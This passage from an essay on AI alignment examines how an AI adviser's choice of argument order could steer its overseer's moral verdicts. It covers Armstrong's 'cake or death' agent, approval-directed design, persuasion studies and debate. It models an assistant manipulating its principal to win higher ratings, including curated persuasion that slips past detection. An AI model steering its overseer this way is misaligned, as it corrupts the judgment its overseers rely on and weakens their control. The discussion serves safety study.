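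Carlsmith presents the puzzle as one about which material to include, but once everything is included, it becomes a puzzle about order. Suppose Hugh's reflection includes reading both the novel and a memoir by a woman who nursed her brother through a long illness, and he reads each attentively and to the end. If he reads the memoir first, the novel may strike him as shallow. If he reads the novel first, he may see the woman in the memoir as someone whose family used her.

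### Looking for a privileged sequence

For questions with checkable answers, like the one about the diamond, a designer can test several orders and keep the one that works best. Moral questions don't allow this check, even for someone who believes in independent moral facts. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that people should balance intuitions against principles in ethics in whatever way works in physics or mathematics. A believer in moral facts could reasonably bet on that, though the bet assumes that moral questions resemble the others. On the constitutive view, there is no reason to make this bet. If simple theories do well in physics, that is presumably because the truth there is often simple, which doesn't mean that Hugh ought to have simple values.

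The defender might instead say that the right sequence is the neutral one, which simply gives Hugh the facts. The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that there is no neutral way to present facts. He was criticizing Richard Brandt, who proposed to define a good thing as one that a person would want after "value-free reflection". In this reflection, the person relies on logic, the science of the day and publicly available evidence, and represents each relevant item to himself repeatedly and vividly.

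Hugh, for example, can picture £5,000 of savings as a number on a statement, as three months' rent or as the evening when he has to ask a friend for help. All three are accurate, but they would probably move him by different amounts. Asking him to picture things vividly doesn't settle which to use, because he can vividly picture both the awkward evening and his brother's first day on the course, and there is no obvious way to measure whether the two are equally vivid. Whoever chooses these details therefore influences what Hugh will want.

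We might still be able to rule out some sequences. Carlsmith discusses the idea that persuasion is suspect when it would have worked whatever its content. Someone who can talk Hugh into anything is a poor guide, whatever conclusion they argue for. Order effects look like a clear case, since under the half-weight rule the opening argument gains an advantage from its position alone. But every sequence has an opening argument, so all six orders fail the test equally. The egoist novel, meanwhile, passes the test because it persuades through its content. Carlsmith also notes that some influences people are happy with would fail, such as attachment to a home town, since someone who had grown up elsewhere would have become attached to that place instead.

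### Will the verdicts converge?

The most hopeful reply is that the verdicts differ only because the reflections are too short. There is good reason to expect this on factual questions, since people who update by Bayes' rule on the same growing body of evidence usually come to agree, provided none of them ruled out the truth at the start. On the constitutive view, no independent truth produces the evidence, so agreement would have to come from Hugh's psychology.

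Under the half-weight rule, the order in which Hugh first hears his three arguments could affect his verdict however many times he reconsiders them. Suppose he goes over them in a fresh random order each time, and they never lose their force. After one pass he approves in two thirds of cases. If he refuses, he ends at −0.5, and he can recover only if both favourable arguments come first in the second pass. They take him to 0 and then to +1, and the unpaid loan brings him down only to +0.25. In any other order he finishes the second pass at −1. From there even the most favourable order only gets him to 0 before he hears about the unpaid loan, which then counts in full, so he can no longer approve. He therefore approves in seven cases out of nine after two passes, and in the same proportion after a thousand.

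In the other two cases Hugh refuses, and he grows more certain with each pass. If asked whether further thought had supported his judgment, he would truthfully say yes, and so would the Hugh who sends the money.

Real people aren't bound by this rule, and their reflections may agree more often. Carlsmith thinks partial agreement is plausible. He doubts that many versions of himself he would take seriously would end up wanting to fill the universe with helium, whatever they read and in whatever order. But agreement wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. He imagines an idea so captivating that it takes over everyone who reflects for long enough. Every route would then lead to the same verdict, and the constitutive view would give no grounds for calling it a mistake.

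### Counting only the verdicts that hold in most orders

If verdicts agree on some questions, Arthur could act on those and treat the rest as open. This is probably good enough for many decisions. A verdict that stays the same in every order is at least not a product of the order, and disagreement would be a useful warning that Hugh ought to look at the matter himself.

For the loan, though, the result depends on how large a majority someone chooses to require. A simple majority of orders favors sending the money, but if the rule requires three-quarters, there is no verdict. Arthur would then presumably leave the money where it is, which for Hugh's brother is the same as a refusal.

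The count also depends on how many arguments there are, which is partly a matter of description. The rescue and the course could be described as one argument, "he deserves it and it will help him", worth 2 points. Then there are only two orders, and Hugh approves in one of them. Each favourable argument could instead be split into two halves worth half a point each. Hugh then hears five arguments and approves in 96 of the 120 orders. So he approves in 50%, 67% or 80% of orders, depending on whether the same considerations, with the same total strength, are counted as two, three or five arguments.

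Excluding orders that make no sense can also change the result. If Hugh can't appreciate the point about the unpaid loan until he has thought about the rescue, he approves in all three remaining orders. If he can't appreciate the rescue until he has thought about the unpaid loan, he refuses in two of the three remaining orders.

What a majority verdict means depends on the role the verdict plays. If it is evidence, agreement across orders is weaker support than it seems, because the six reflections aren't independent. In each one, the same man with the same prejudices hears the same three arguments, so if Hugh is too soft on his brother, he will be too soft in most of them. Defenders of the constitutive view have to explain why the most common verdict across the imagined evenings should have authority over Hugh. He would probably have reached that verdict, but this only shows that it was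 likely, and he might reasonably care more about which evening he would have been proud of.

### Averaging over the orders

Arthur may end up averaging over the orders without anyone telling it to, because it acts on Hugh's expected rating and may not know which order he would hear the arguments in. If the six orders are equally likely, Hugh's average score is (4 × 1.25 − 2 × 0.5) / 6, or about +0.67, so Arthur sends the money.

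Averaging and counting can give opposite answers. Suppose the unpaid loan is more serious, worth −2.5. Hugh now ends at +0.75 if he hears about it last, +0.25 if second and −1.5 if first. He still approves in four of the six orders, but his average score is about −0.17. Only averaging takes into account how strongly he refuses. A designer who hoped to avoid choosing an order now has to choose how to combine the results, and that choice decides whether Hugh's brother gets the money.

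The case for averaging is strongest when the verdicts are evidence. If each order pushes Hugh's estimate of repayment off by a different amount, averaging partly cancels the errors, though it doesn't remove an error that all the orders share.

If the verdict is what makes an answer right, it isn't obvious what an average of verdicts represents. Suppose four reflections end with Hugh deciding to send £5,000 and two end with him sending nothing. The average is about £3,333, which won't pay for a £5,000 course and which none of the six Hughs would choose. Carlsmith makes the related point that drawing one idealized self at random, or having them all vote or negotiate, again raises the question of which procedure to trust. He doesn't conclude that these methods are all equally good, since people who can't agree on a voting system can still agree to reject one under which everybody loses.

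### Letting Hugh choose the sequence

If Hugh chooses the arguments and their order, the proposal has to say which version of him does the choosing, even if he could set his own agenda in practice. Giving him the choice seems natural, since the verdict is meant to be his.

It could be Hugh as he is now. He might decide today that he always wants to hear the objections first, because he knows he is soft-hearted. This makes the sequence his own, and on a factual question it may well improve his judgment. But Carlsmith finds three difficulties with resting a person's values on such a choice:

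- Hugh may be as torn about procedure as he is about the loan. He might choose one order on a sunny morning and another after a bad night, and give different answers again if someone asked which mood to trust.
- His preferences about procedure are only some of his preferences. It isn't clear why his opinion about the order of an agenda should outrank his affection for his brother, when the agenda may decide whether that affection survives.
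- Once his present choice fixes the procedure, he has no way to find out that he chose badly. A person who learned that his favourite method of reflection would make him give up something he cherished might reasonably take that as an objection to the method.

The other candidate is Hugh as he would be after ideal reflection. This is circular, because the choice of sequence was supposed to determine what ideal reflection is. Carlsmith compares it to choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

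A defender could break the circle by accepting any sequence that Hugh would endorse after going through it. Carlsmith objects that a process can earn this endorsement too easily. Whoever could brainwash a person into wanting nothing but paperclips could probably also make him believe that the brainwashing had shown him the truth. The egoist who has read the novel is glad that he read it. In the loan example, whether Hugh sends the money or refuses, he thinks that his evening went well because it led him to what he now regards as the right decision, so all six orders pass the test.

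In a harder test, each Hugh would judge the other's evening. The Hugh who refused would say whether the sequence that ended in approval was a fair way to reach a decision, leaving aside what he thinks of the result. A sequence would fail if only the people who went through it accepted it. This would catch some kinds of brainwashing, though brainwashed people might be as stubborn about other people's sequences as they are about their own. The test would not decide between two sequences that both Hughs consider fair, and they would probably consider honest orderings of the same three arguments fair.

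Telling Hugh the results beforehand doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose he learns that he will refuse if he hears about the unpaid loan first and agree otherwise. Like the altruist with the novel in his hand, he then knows which verdict each order would lead him to, and still has to decide which order to trust.

### Accepting some dependence

Lukas Gloor would not expect anything to remove all of this dependence, and he thinks some of it is harmless. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he argues that people partly discover their values and partly make them. Through reflection, a person may discover an implication of his principles that he hadn't noticed. But an idea like "doing good impartially" has several defensible precise versions, and which one appeals to him depends partly on who he is and how he went about reflecting. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined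 if even all the facts about him don't single out one set of values as his.

Gloor compares this with athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter develop different bodies, and neither misunderstands what fitness is. Someone who knows that both are open to them can train wholeheartedly for the marathon without thinking sprinters are mistaken. Gloor thinks that someone who sees several defensible moral views can likewise commit to one of them or leave the question open.

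Gloor does consider under-defined values a problem when a person would change how he reflects if he noticed an assumption he had been relying on. Hugh can check for this. He refuses his brother, then learns that he would have agreed if he had heard about the rescue first. If he accepts this and stands by the refusal, Gloor would see nothing wrong. If he is dismayed and wants to think again, he hasn't finished reflecting. This condition is less demanding than requiring all the sequences to agree, but harder to meet than the test of endorsement, because Hugh has to keep his view after learning how it came about.

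One commenter on Gloor's essay doubts that anyone should settle their views early. He expects to meet many new arguments, perhaps with the help of technology that improves his intelligence, and can't see why a persuasive one wouldn't change his mind. Gloor answers that a conviction is little more than confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that this confidence can be misplaced. He adds that waiting is also risky. Someone who already cares deeply about something, and understands the alternatives, could lose it by handing the question over to a long process of reflection that might go wrong. People therefore have to judge for themselves when to stop reflecting.

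This is a good account of how someone might live with path dependence in his own life. It is less convincing when the decision affects other people. The sprinter loses nothing when someone else takes up the marathon, but Hugh's brother loses his course if Hugh happens to think of the unpaid loan first. His brother could fairly complain, and Hugh can't answer him by saying that he partly creates his own values.

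Carlsmith goes further than Gloor and gives up the premise that the verdict settles the matter. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every method of reflection led to it. On this view, the verdicts Hugh would reach are advice from possible versions of himself, and the real Hugh decides how much weight to give them. The advice may conflict, which is inconvenient but not contradictory.

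That removes the logical problem for Hugh, but he has to be there. Arthur's appeal was that it could act on a predicted verdict without taking up Hugh's time. If it asks him about the loan and shows him that his verdict depends on the order, he can make the choice that Gloor and Carlsmith describe. If it predicts his answer using one order and sends a polite refusal, Hugh hasn't chosen anything, and his brother loses the loan because of a setting in Arthur's model of Hugh.

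## Steering a verdict by choosing what is heard

Arthur's model of Hugh happened to put the unpaid debt first, and nobody chose that setting in order to refuse the loan. But an Arthur that can predict what Hugh will conclude from each order could steer him by choosing an order because of the conclusion it leads to.

Arthur has a motive to steer Hugh's verdict if its training rewards high ratings. The designers hope that Arthur will raise Hugh's rating by finding a better action. For example, it might spend a week negotiating a repayment plan with Hugh's brother, which lifts the rating from 0.5 to 0.6. But in the belief-adjustment model, two arguments for the loan and two against leave Hugh's rating at 0.22 in one order and 0.78 in another. Choosing the better order raises the rating more than the repayment plan does, with no negotiation. Arthur can steer this way without wanting to deceive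 anyone, because it only has to predict Hugh well and prefer higher ratings.

Changing Hugh's views can also raise Arthur's ratings for longer than changing the action. A better plan for the loan raises one rating, by at most 1. If Arthur persuades Hugh that loyalty matters more than caution, and this adds 0.05 to the rating of each of the next hundred favours Arthur does for his family, the total gain is 5. An AI that plans over many decisions therefore has the strongest reason to change the overseer's general outlook, and he is also least likely to notice that kind of change.

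### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) is an early description of this problem. It considers an agent that learns its values by asking people questions. If the agent has a good model of them, it can choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired or especially alert, or ask leading questions. In the trolley problem, people judge pulling the lever and pushing the man differently, so an agent that generalises from simple cases could present whichever version gets the answer it wants. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers and send itself the answers.

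Armstrong's main example is named after the Eddie Izzard sketch "Cake or Death". An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the right thing to do is bake cakes and a 50% chance that it is to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its makers which is right. It already knows that they will say cake. If it asks, it will value only cake and bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, each of which counts for half, for a total of 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask and would give up some value to do so.

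The agent can foresee which way the answer will move its values, yet it hasn't moved them already. Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Let C(u) mean that the set of values *u* is correct. Then for every action *a* open to the agent,

E(P(C(u) given a)) = P(C(u))

The agent can still learn. An answer may move its probability for cake from 50% to 100% or to 0%, as long as the agent considers the two outcomes equally likely beforehand. But it can't choose an action that moves the probability in a direction it can predict. The same rule applies to the judge's beliefs in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example.

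This condition still isn't strict enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but will only find out later which is easier. It expects a value of 1.5. If a reliable source then tells it that the harder option is the moral one, it will make one item and get 1, so it avoids the source. Yet its probability for cake is 50% on average whether it listens or not. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact as well, including here which option is easier. He admits that it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

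He also proposes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function switches from *u* to *v*, an adjustment subtracts the utility it expects under *v* and adds the utility it would have expected under *u*, so it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. If designers could adjust Arthur's utility in the same way when Hugh's standards change, Arthur would have no reason to steer Hugh, but it would also have no reason to inform him.

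Suppose the designers instead applied the first condition directly to Hugh, so that no presentation may change the rating Arthur expects him to give. This rules out rearranging the arguments to get a yes, but it still allows gambles. Say Hugh rates sending the money at 0.45 and declining at 0.5. Arthur finds a presentation that raises the rating for sending to 0.55 four times out of five and lowers it to 0.05 otherwise. The average is still 0.45, but Arthur now sends the money four times out of five instead of never. A stricter rule that banned such gambles would also ban useful information, because information spreads out Hugh's ratings in the same way.

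### Asking the overseer as he is now

Approval-directed design is a response to this. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, distinguishes two versions of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward. In the easy problem, an agent that maximises expected reward has a reason to tamper with whatever supplies it. An agent that scores its plans with its present utility function avoids this, because it gains nothing by changing that function. In the hard problem, the utility function refers to what a human likes, which the agent can usually manipulate too. An approval-directed agent avoids the hard problem by seeking approval for each individual action instead of planning ahead to maximise approval overall.

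Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, illustrates the idea with the plan "brainwash the human". The brainwashed human would rate the result highly, but the agent consults the human as he is now, and he dislikes the plan. If Arthur proposed to arrange the arguments so that Hugh would say yes, Hugh might rate the proposal 0.1 today, and the 0.78 he would give after hearing them in that order would not count.

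Byrnes sees the same thing in human pride. A man who prides himself on his honesty usually admires someone who values honesty. He would love that person's approval and might be able to win it with a trick, but as soon as he thinks of the trick, he imagines that person being appalled, and this puts him off. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a powerful general intelligence can work this way, though he doesn't claim to know how to build an AI that does.

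He takes two obstacles from Demski. An AI considers far too many plans for a person to rate, so it needs a learned substitute for the person, which may be wrong. The person may also not understand the plan. If the AI is inventing new nanotechnology, its overseer may have no idea whether an approach is promising.

Reflective approval has another problem, even if Arthur's model of Hugh is perfect and Hugh understands everything. Reflection happens in steps, and at each step Arthur can ask how Hugh, as he is at that point, would rate hearing a particular argument next. Hugh sees nothing wrong with hearing about his brother's course, but hearing about it shifts his opinion slightly, and this slightly different Hugh rates the next step. Hugh would have rejected a plan to get him to say yes in ten steps, but nobody asks him about that plan.

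### How small choices add up

Suppose each argument Hugh would naturally come across shifts his verdict by a random amount, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where positive shifts favour the loan. After ten arguments, his total shift is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2.

Suppose that in each round a curator finds five such arguments, predicts the effect of each and shows Hugh the most favourable one. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the largest of the five shifts averages about 1.16, so after ten rounds Hugh has moved by about 11.6 on average. Without a curator, he would move at least that far in the same direction about once in 8,500 reflections.

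Nothing about any single round looks suspicious. About one natural argument in eight shifts Hugh by 1.16 or more, and each of the ten is something that a friend might have said. The steered total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the natural spread grows only with its square root, so steering that is invisible over one round becomes overwhelming over many. The curator's range of choice matters too:

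| Arguments to choose from each round | Average shift per round | Total after 10 rounds | Total as a multiple of the natural spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25.1 | 7.9 |

Choosing from 100 arguments instead of 5 takes twenty times as much searching but only about doubles the effect. A curator gains more from extra rounds than from a larger pool, so a long reflection, which was supposed to make Hugh's verdict more reliable, gives the curator more chances to steer it.

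If Hugh sends the money whenever his total is above 3, he sends it in about 17% of natural reflections. He almost always sends it when a curator who favours the loan picks the best of five, and almost never when the curator opposes it.

The calculation generously assumes that the curator predicts every shift exactly and never runs out of fresh arguments. If the predictions had a correlation of only 0.3 with the real shifts, the total after ten rounds would be about 3.5, slightly more than one natural spread. Hugh might also become harder to move as he settles on a view, and then the total would level off.

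### Measurements of AI persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this on people. They had 76,977 British adults talk about political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

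In part of the study, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor picked the one it scored highest. With openly available models, this added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with that of a much larger commercial model. With commercial models, there was no gain in one study and a gain of 0.8 points in the next.

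So selection works, but its effect was limited. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their draft replies were more alike, which left the predictor less to choose from. The predictor also chose only among replies written under the same instructions, so a wider choice might have had a larger effect. Information about the individual added surprisingly little, 0.4 points on average. The researchers gave the models facts such as a participant's age, politics and initial opinion, whereas an assistant like Arthur would have years of Hugh's messages.

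The most effective persuasion strategy was an instruction to provide facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. It also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under others. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. A model trying to make more claims seems to get a larger share of them wrong.

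*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Afterwards 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

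The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Limiting how much Hugh hears per minute might therefore reduce an AI adviser's persuasiveness only to about that of a very good human adviser, who would still be quite persuasive.

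The people being persuaded were poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. So an overseer who trusts himself to notice when an adviser misleads him is probably overconfident.

Approval can also be an action, such as tapping "yes", and arguments may affect a person's actions differently from his opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 people and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on signing was almost uncorrelated with the effect on opinions (0.05). Providing information about the issue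 was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI whose training rewards taps could therefore learn to get them from Hugh without changing what he thinks.

These experiments measure persuasion, and it is hard to say what they imply about reflection. Participants heard only one side, usually for less than fifteen minutes, and answered at once. The control groups in the 2026 studies talked about something unrelated to politics, so the measured effect includes changes of mind that came from learning relevant facts, which are not manipulation.

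The later results are also ambiguous. When 2,782 participants in the debating experiments were contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. People may have forgotten good reasons or recovered from bad ones. Either way, Hugh's verdict straight after such a conversation is a poor guide to his verdict next year. Advisers who talk to him every day might sustain the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things still to test.

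### Whether a defender could discount it

If Hugh can't protect himself, an AI on his side might do it for him. Christiano and Wei Dai argued about this online in 2021. Christiano imagined a future in which automated systems read most of his messages first and told him what effect the sender intended. Dai asked him to suppose that an attacker instructs an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name until Christiano adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends. The AI also avoids saying anything that Christiano's systems would flag. Dai asked how the systems could distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about morality.

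Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. His clearest case is an attacker who generates many messages and sends the one most likely to work, as the curator did when it chose the best of five. A defender with the same abilities will predict the message's effect too, and can then explain the error if the message contains a false claim, or help him respond if it contains a threat.

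He also sketched a proof for a simple case. Let X be the judgment Hugh would reach after ideal deliberation, and X′ the judgment he actually reaches. Hugh's AI observes X′ and acts on X″, its best guess about X. An attacker sends Hugh a message to distort X′. If Hugh's AI knows everything the attacker knows, including that the attacker sent the message, then the attacker can't predictably push X″ in any direction. For example, if the message shifts X′ by 1.16 whatever X is, Hugh's AI expects the shift and subtracts it. This is Armstrong's principle applied to the defender's beliefs.

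Christiano points out a drawback of the defence. A message with a predictable effect on Hugh makes his judgment less informative about X, so although the attacker doesn't get the loan, Hugh's AI has less reason to consult Hugh.

In practice, the defender has to detect the steering. Christiano expects it to be unsure at first and to notice after a few messages that they all lean the same way. If the attacker picks the best of five arguments each round, Hugh's total after four rounds averages about 4.7, which natural arguments would exceed only 1% of the time. After seven rounds, they would exceed the average total only 0.1% of the time. An attacker who chooses between only two arguments each round takes 17 rounds to reach the 1% level, but by then has moved Hugh by 9.6, about twice as far.

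Dai's main objection is that the defender may not know what counts as an error. The attack he had in mind imitates a normal philosophical conversation. It may rely on a false philosophical claim that neither the victim nor his AI can recognise as false, unless somebody has worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy. The 1% alarm assumed that natural arguments about the loan average out to zero. If the case for the loan is better, they might instead average 1.16 in its favour. Ten arguments that nobody selected would then also move Hugh by 11.6, and the defender would see nearly the same thing as if someone had steered Hugh.

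Christiano accepted this as a way to understand the worry. A defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder towards a conclusion. But it can't see the messages that the attacker discarded, so it can't tell whether the push is suspicious or good deliberation leads there anyway. He thought this problem could arise only if the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and Hugh and his AI don't, or if the designers want the AI to defer to a process that involves other people. With reflective approval, the second condition normally holds, because Arthur is meant to defer to Hugh's reflection, and Hugh, like anyone, reflects partly by listening to others.

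Dai also worried about how the filter would affect everyone else. He guessed that it might model what an uncompromised Wei Dai would say and treat anything unusual as a sign of attack. But people change their minds, and if he reached a surprising moral conclusion, his own AI might warn him that discussing it would raise his risk of being blocked. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters let through than on what people think. For example, a filter that an eighteenth-century slave trader had trained on his own opinions would probably have blocked the abolitionists. If the filters were badly wrong at the start, people might be unable to correct them together, because a proposal to change a filter looks just like an attack on it.

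Christiano would rather judge a message by its effects than by whether its sender seems compromised, though he agreed that in Dai's case his approach would look much like the one Dai described. He also suggested that during a period of rapid technological change, people could tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good, and leave the hard moral questions for later. That may be wise for civilisation, but it doesn't help Hugh, whose brother needs an answer before the course begins.

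Christiano has the stronger argument on whether Hugh's brother will repay, because experience with borrowers gives the defender a baseline for what natural evidence looks like. On loyalty, the defender instead needs a theory of how good moral deliberation would go. If Hugh's verdict makes the answer right, then X is whatever the ideal process produces. The defender's theory of that process then partly determines the answer the defender is supposed to protect, so the defender is also curating what Hugh hears.

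### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Yudkowsky's theory of extrapolated volition identifies what is right with what people would decide under better conditions. One of those conditions is having time to consider more arguments, "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". The standard example of a hack is a rotating spiral of pixels that changes a person's mind just by being on the screen. The spiral is easy to exclude because it isn't an argument. But ten ordinary arguments that a curator picked from fifty may have an equally strong effect, and none of them is a hack. Any criterion that detects this kind of steering has to apply to how the arguments are chosen as well as to the arguments themselves.

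One candidate test is Carlsmith's, which rejects persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. Each of the ten arguments passes because it persuades through its content, but the curator's method of choosing them fails because it would have worked equally well for the opposite verdict.

One practical check is to ask what Hugh would have concluded if an equally skilled curator had wanted the opposite. Suppose natural arguments favour the loan by 2 points on average, again with a standard deviation of 1. After ten rounds, in each of which the curator picks the best of five arguments for its side, Hugh ends at 31.6 with a friendly curator and 8.4 with a hostile one. He approves either way, so the verdict depends little on the curator. If natural arguments favour the loan by only 0.5, he ends at 16.6 or −6.6, so the curator decides the verdict. The verdict is the same under either curator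 when natural arguments favour one side by more than selection can shift the total. Debate, in which two AI advocates argue for opposite answers, can be seen as an attempt to have both curators choose arguments for the same judge.

The check becomes harder to pass as curators improve. With 100 arguments to choose from, a verdict passes only if the natural balance is more than about 2.5 per argument. A verdict that fails may still be right, since the failure may only show that the question is close and that Hugh is easy to move.

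Another criterion is whether the overseer would endorse the method beforehand, which is in effect the test an approval-directed agent applies. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, shows how difficult this criterion is to apply. Most people object to brainwashing, but hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and a capable AI might be able to brainwash someone in such a conversation. Armstrong points out that people have fallen in love in less time. People approve of these conversations, whether by saying so or by having them, because they assume that ten minutes of talk can't do very much.

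Hugh's answer depends on how Arthur describes the method. He says yes if Arthur asks whether they might talk about the loan, but he probably says no if it asks whether it may choose, from several hundred possible conversations, the one that ends with him sending the money. Both requests describe the same ten-minute conversation. The test is meaningful only if the description includes the selection and the predicted result.

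The prior-consent test can mislead even when the description is honest. If a smoker asks Arthur to show him whatever would make him quit, few people would call that manipulation, although it is steering. A man who suspects that he would give up meat if he read about slaughterhouses might refuse to read about them. His refusal shows that he wants to keep his present view, but it is little evidence of whether the reading would mislead him. Requiring his consent would therefore protect his present view even if it is a bad one.

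The remaining criterion is whether Hugh would endorse the method after learning how the selection worked. Arthur would have to tell him that it had considered fifty arguments, shown him the ten most likely to persuade him, and withheld the other forty, which he could now read. Hugh can then correct much of the damage on factual matters by treating the favourable case for repayment as one that Arthur could have assembled anyway, and by looking at what Arthur left out. On loyalty, he may find that he cares more about his brother than before, and see no reason to care less because Arthur had planned it.

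Nobody knows how well this kind of disclosure works. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its persuasive effect. But that label tells people only where an argument came from and doesn't show them the forty others that were left out.

Disclosure also requires a record of what the curator discarded, which Christiano's defender lacked. An outside attacker would never hand one over, but Arthur's designers could require Arthur to keep one. That works if Arthur selects arguments during the conversation, as the predictor did when it picked one reply from a dozen. But if years of training on Hugh's ratings have taught Arthur to think of the persuasive argument first, the selection took place during training, and there is no list of rejected arguments to show Hugh. The designers would then have to compare Arthur with a version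 that had never learned from anyone's approval, and show Hugh what that version would have told him about the loan.

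## Debate between opposed AI advocates

If Arthur keeps no list of the arguments it rejected, its designers could have a second AI look for them. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who picks the winner. If Arthur leaves something out because it would weaken the case for the loan, its opponent has a reason to tell Hugh.

### Three meanings of balance

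"Balance" in hearing both sides can mean at least three things: equal time for each side, weight in proportion to merit, or a hearing for every serious position.

Suppose twelve considerations bear on whether Hugh's brother will repay him, nine favourable and three unfavourable, and each doubles the odds for its side. If Hugh starts at even odds and hears all twelve, he ends at 64 to 1, or 98%. If he has time for only four, equal time gives him two from each side and leaves him at 50%. Dividing the time in proportion to the number of considerations on each side gives him three favourable and one unfavourable, which takes him to 80%, much nearer the right answer. But whoever divides the time this way has to know already that the favourable considerations outnumber the unfavourable ones three to one, which is what Hugh was trying to find out.

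Giving every serious position a hearing means covering the possible answers, not the evidence. Hugh could send the £5,000, refuse, lend half, pay the college directly or give his brother a gift. If "send it" and "refuse" get thirty minutes each, the discussion is balanced in time, but Hugh never hears about paying the college.

Debate gives the two advocates equal time. Its proponents hope that the overseer will then weigh the arguments by merit, because the side with better evidence should find it easier to win. Equal time for two sides does not ensure that a third position is heard.

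### The rules

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. It has four steps:

1. Both AI systems see the question.
2. Each states its answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss.

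The judge's instructions might read, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One model can play both sides in training and improve by competing with itself, as Go programs have done. After training, it can state its answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict the judge's decisions, to reduce the human time needed. Hugh might therefore judge a few hundred debates about money and family, and Arthur would then propose whatever it expected it could defend to him.

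In a debate, the opponent's role is to cancel the effect of selecting arguments. In the earlier model of steering, a curator who picked the best of five arguments moved Hugh by 1.16 points a round. If two curators with opposite aims take five rounds each, one moves him 5.8 points towards the loan and the other moves him 5.8 points away from it, so on average he ends up where unselected arguments would have taken him.

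This works only if the two advocates are equally skilled. If the loan's opponent picks from 20 arguments and its supporter picks from 5, Hugh ends up about 3.5 points against the loan, which is more than ten unselected arguments would typically move him. Training one model to play both sides makes a mismatch less likely. It also makes the two sides' interests directly opposed, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make up for a less capable decision maker under that condition.

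### A debate about a holiday

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. The debaters are called Alice and Bob:

- Alice answers "Alaska". The judge can't tell whether there is a better destination.
- Bob answers "Bali". It sounds warmer, so the judge now prefers Bali.
- Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge goes back to Alaska.
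- Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge goes back to Bali.

The debate ends when one side resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge's own confidence doesn't end the debate, because the judge may feel sure after any turn and still be wrong.

Alice would still lose if she changed her answer to Hawaii, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule gives each debater a reason to open with its best answer, since otherwise the other will win by naming a better one.

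A debate follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant to the holiday, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. In the earlier example, hearing every argument and reply about Hugh's loan would have taken about a hundred hours, while one line of five statements takes fifty minutes. Irving and colleagues argue that this line is evidence about all the others because each side chose the strongest move it could find, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better.

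This differs from reflection in Christiano's earlier work, where Hugh considers the matter at length. In debate, he hears very little and relies on the competition between the advocates to choose what he hears.

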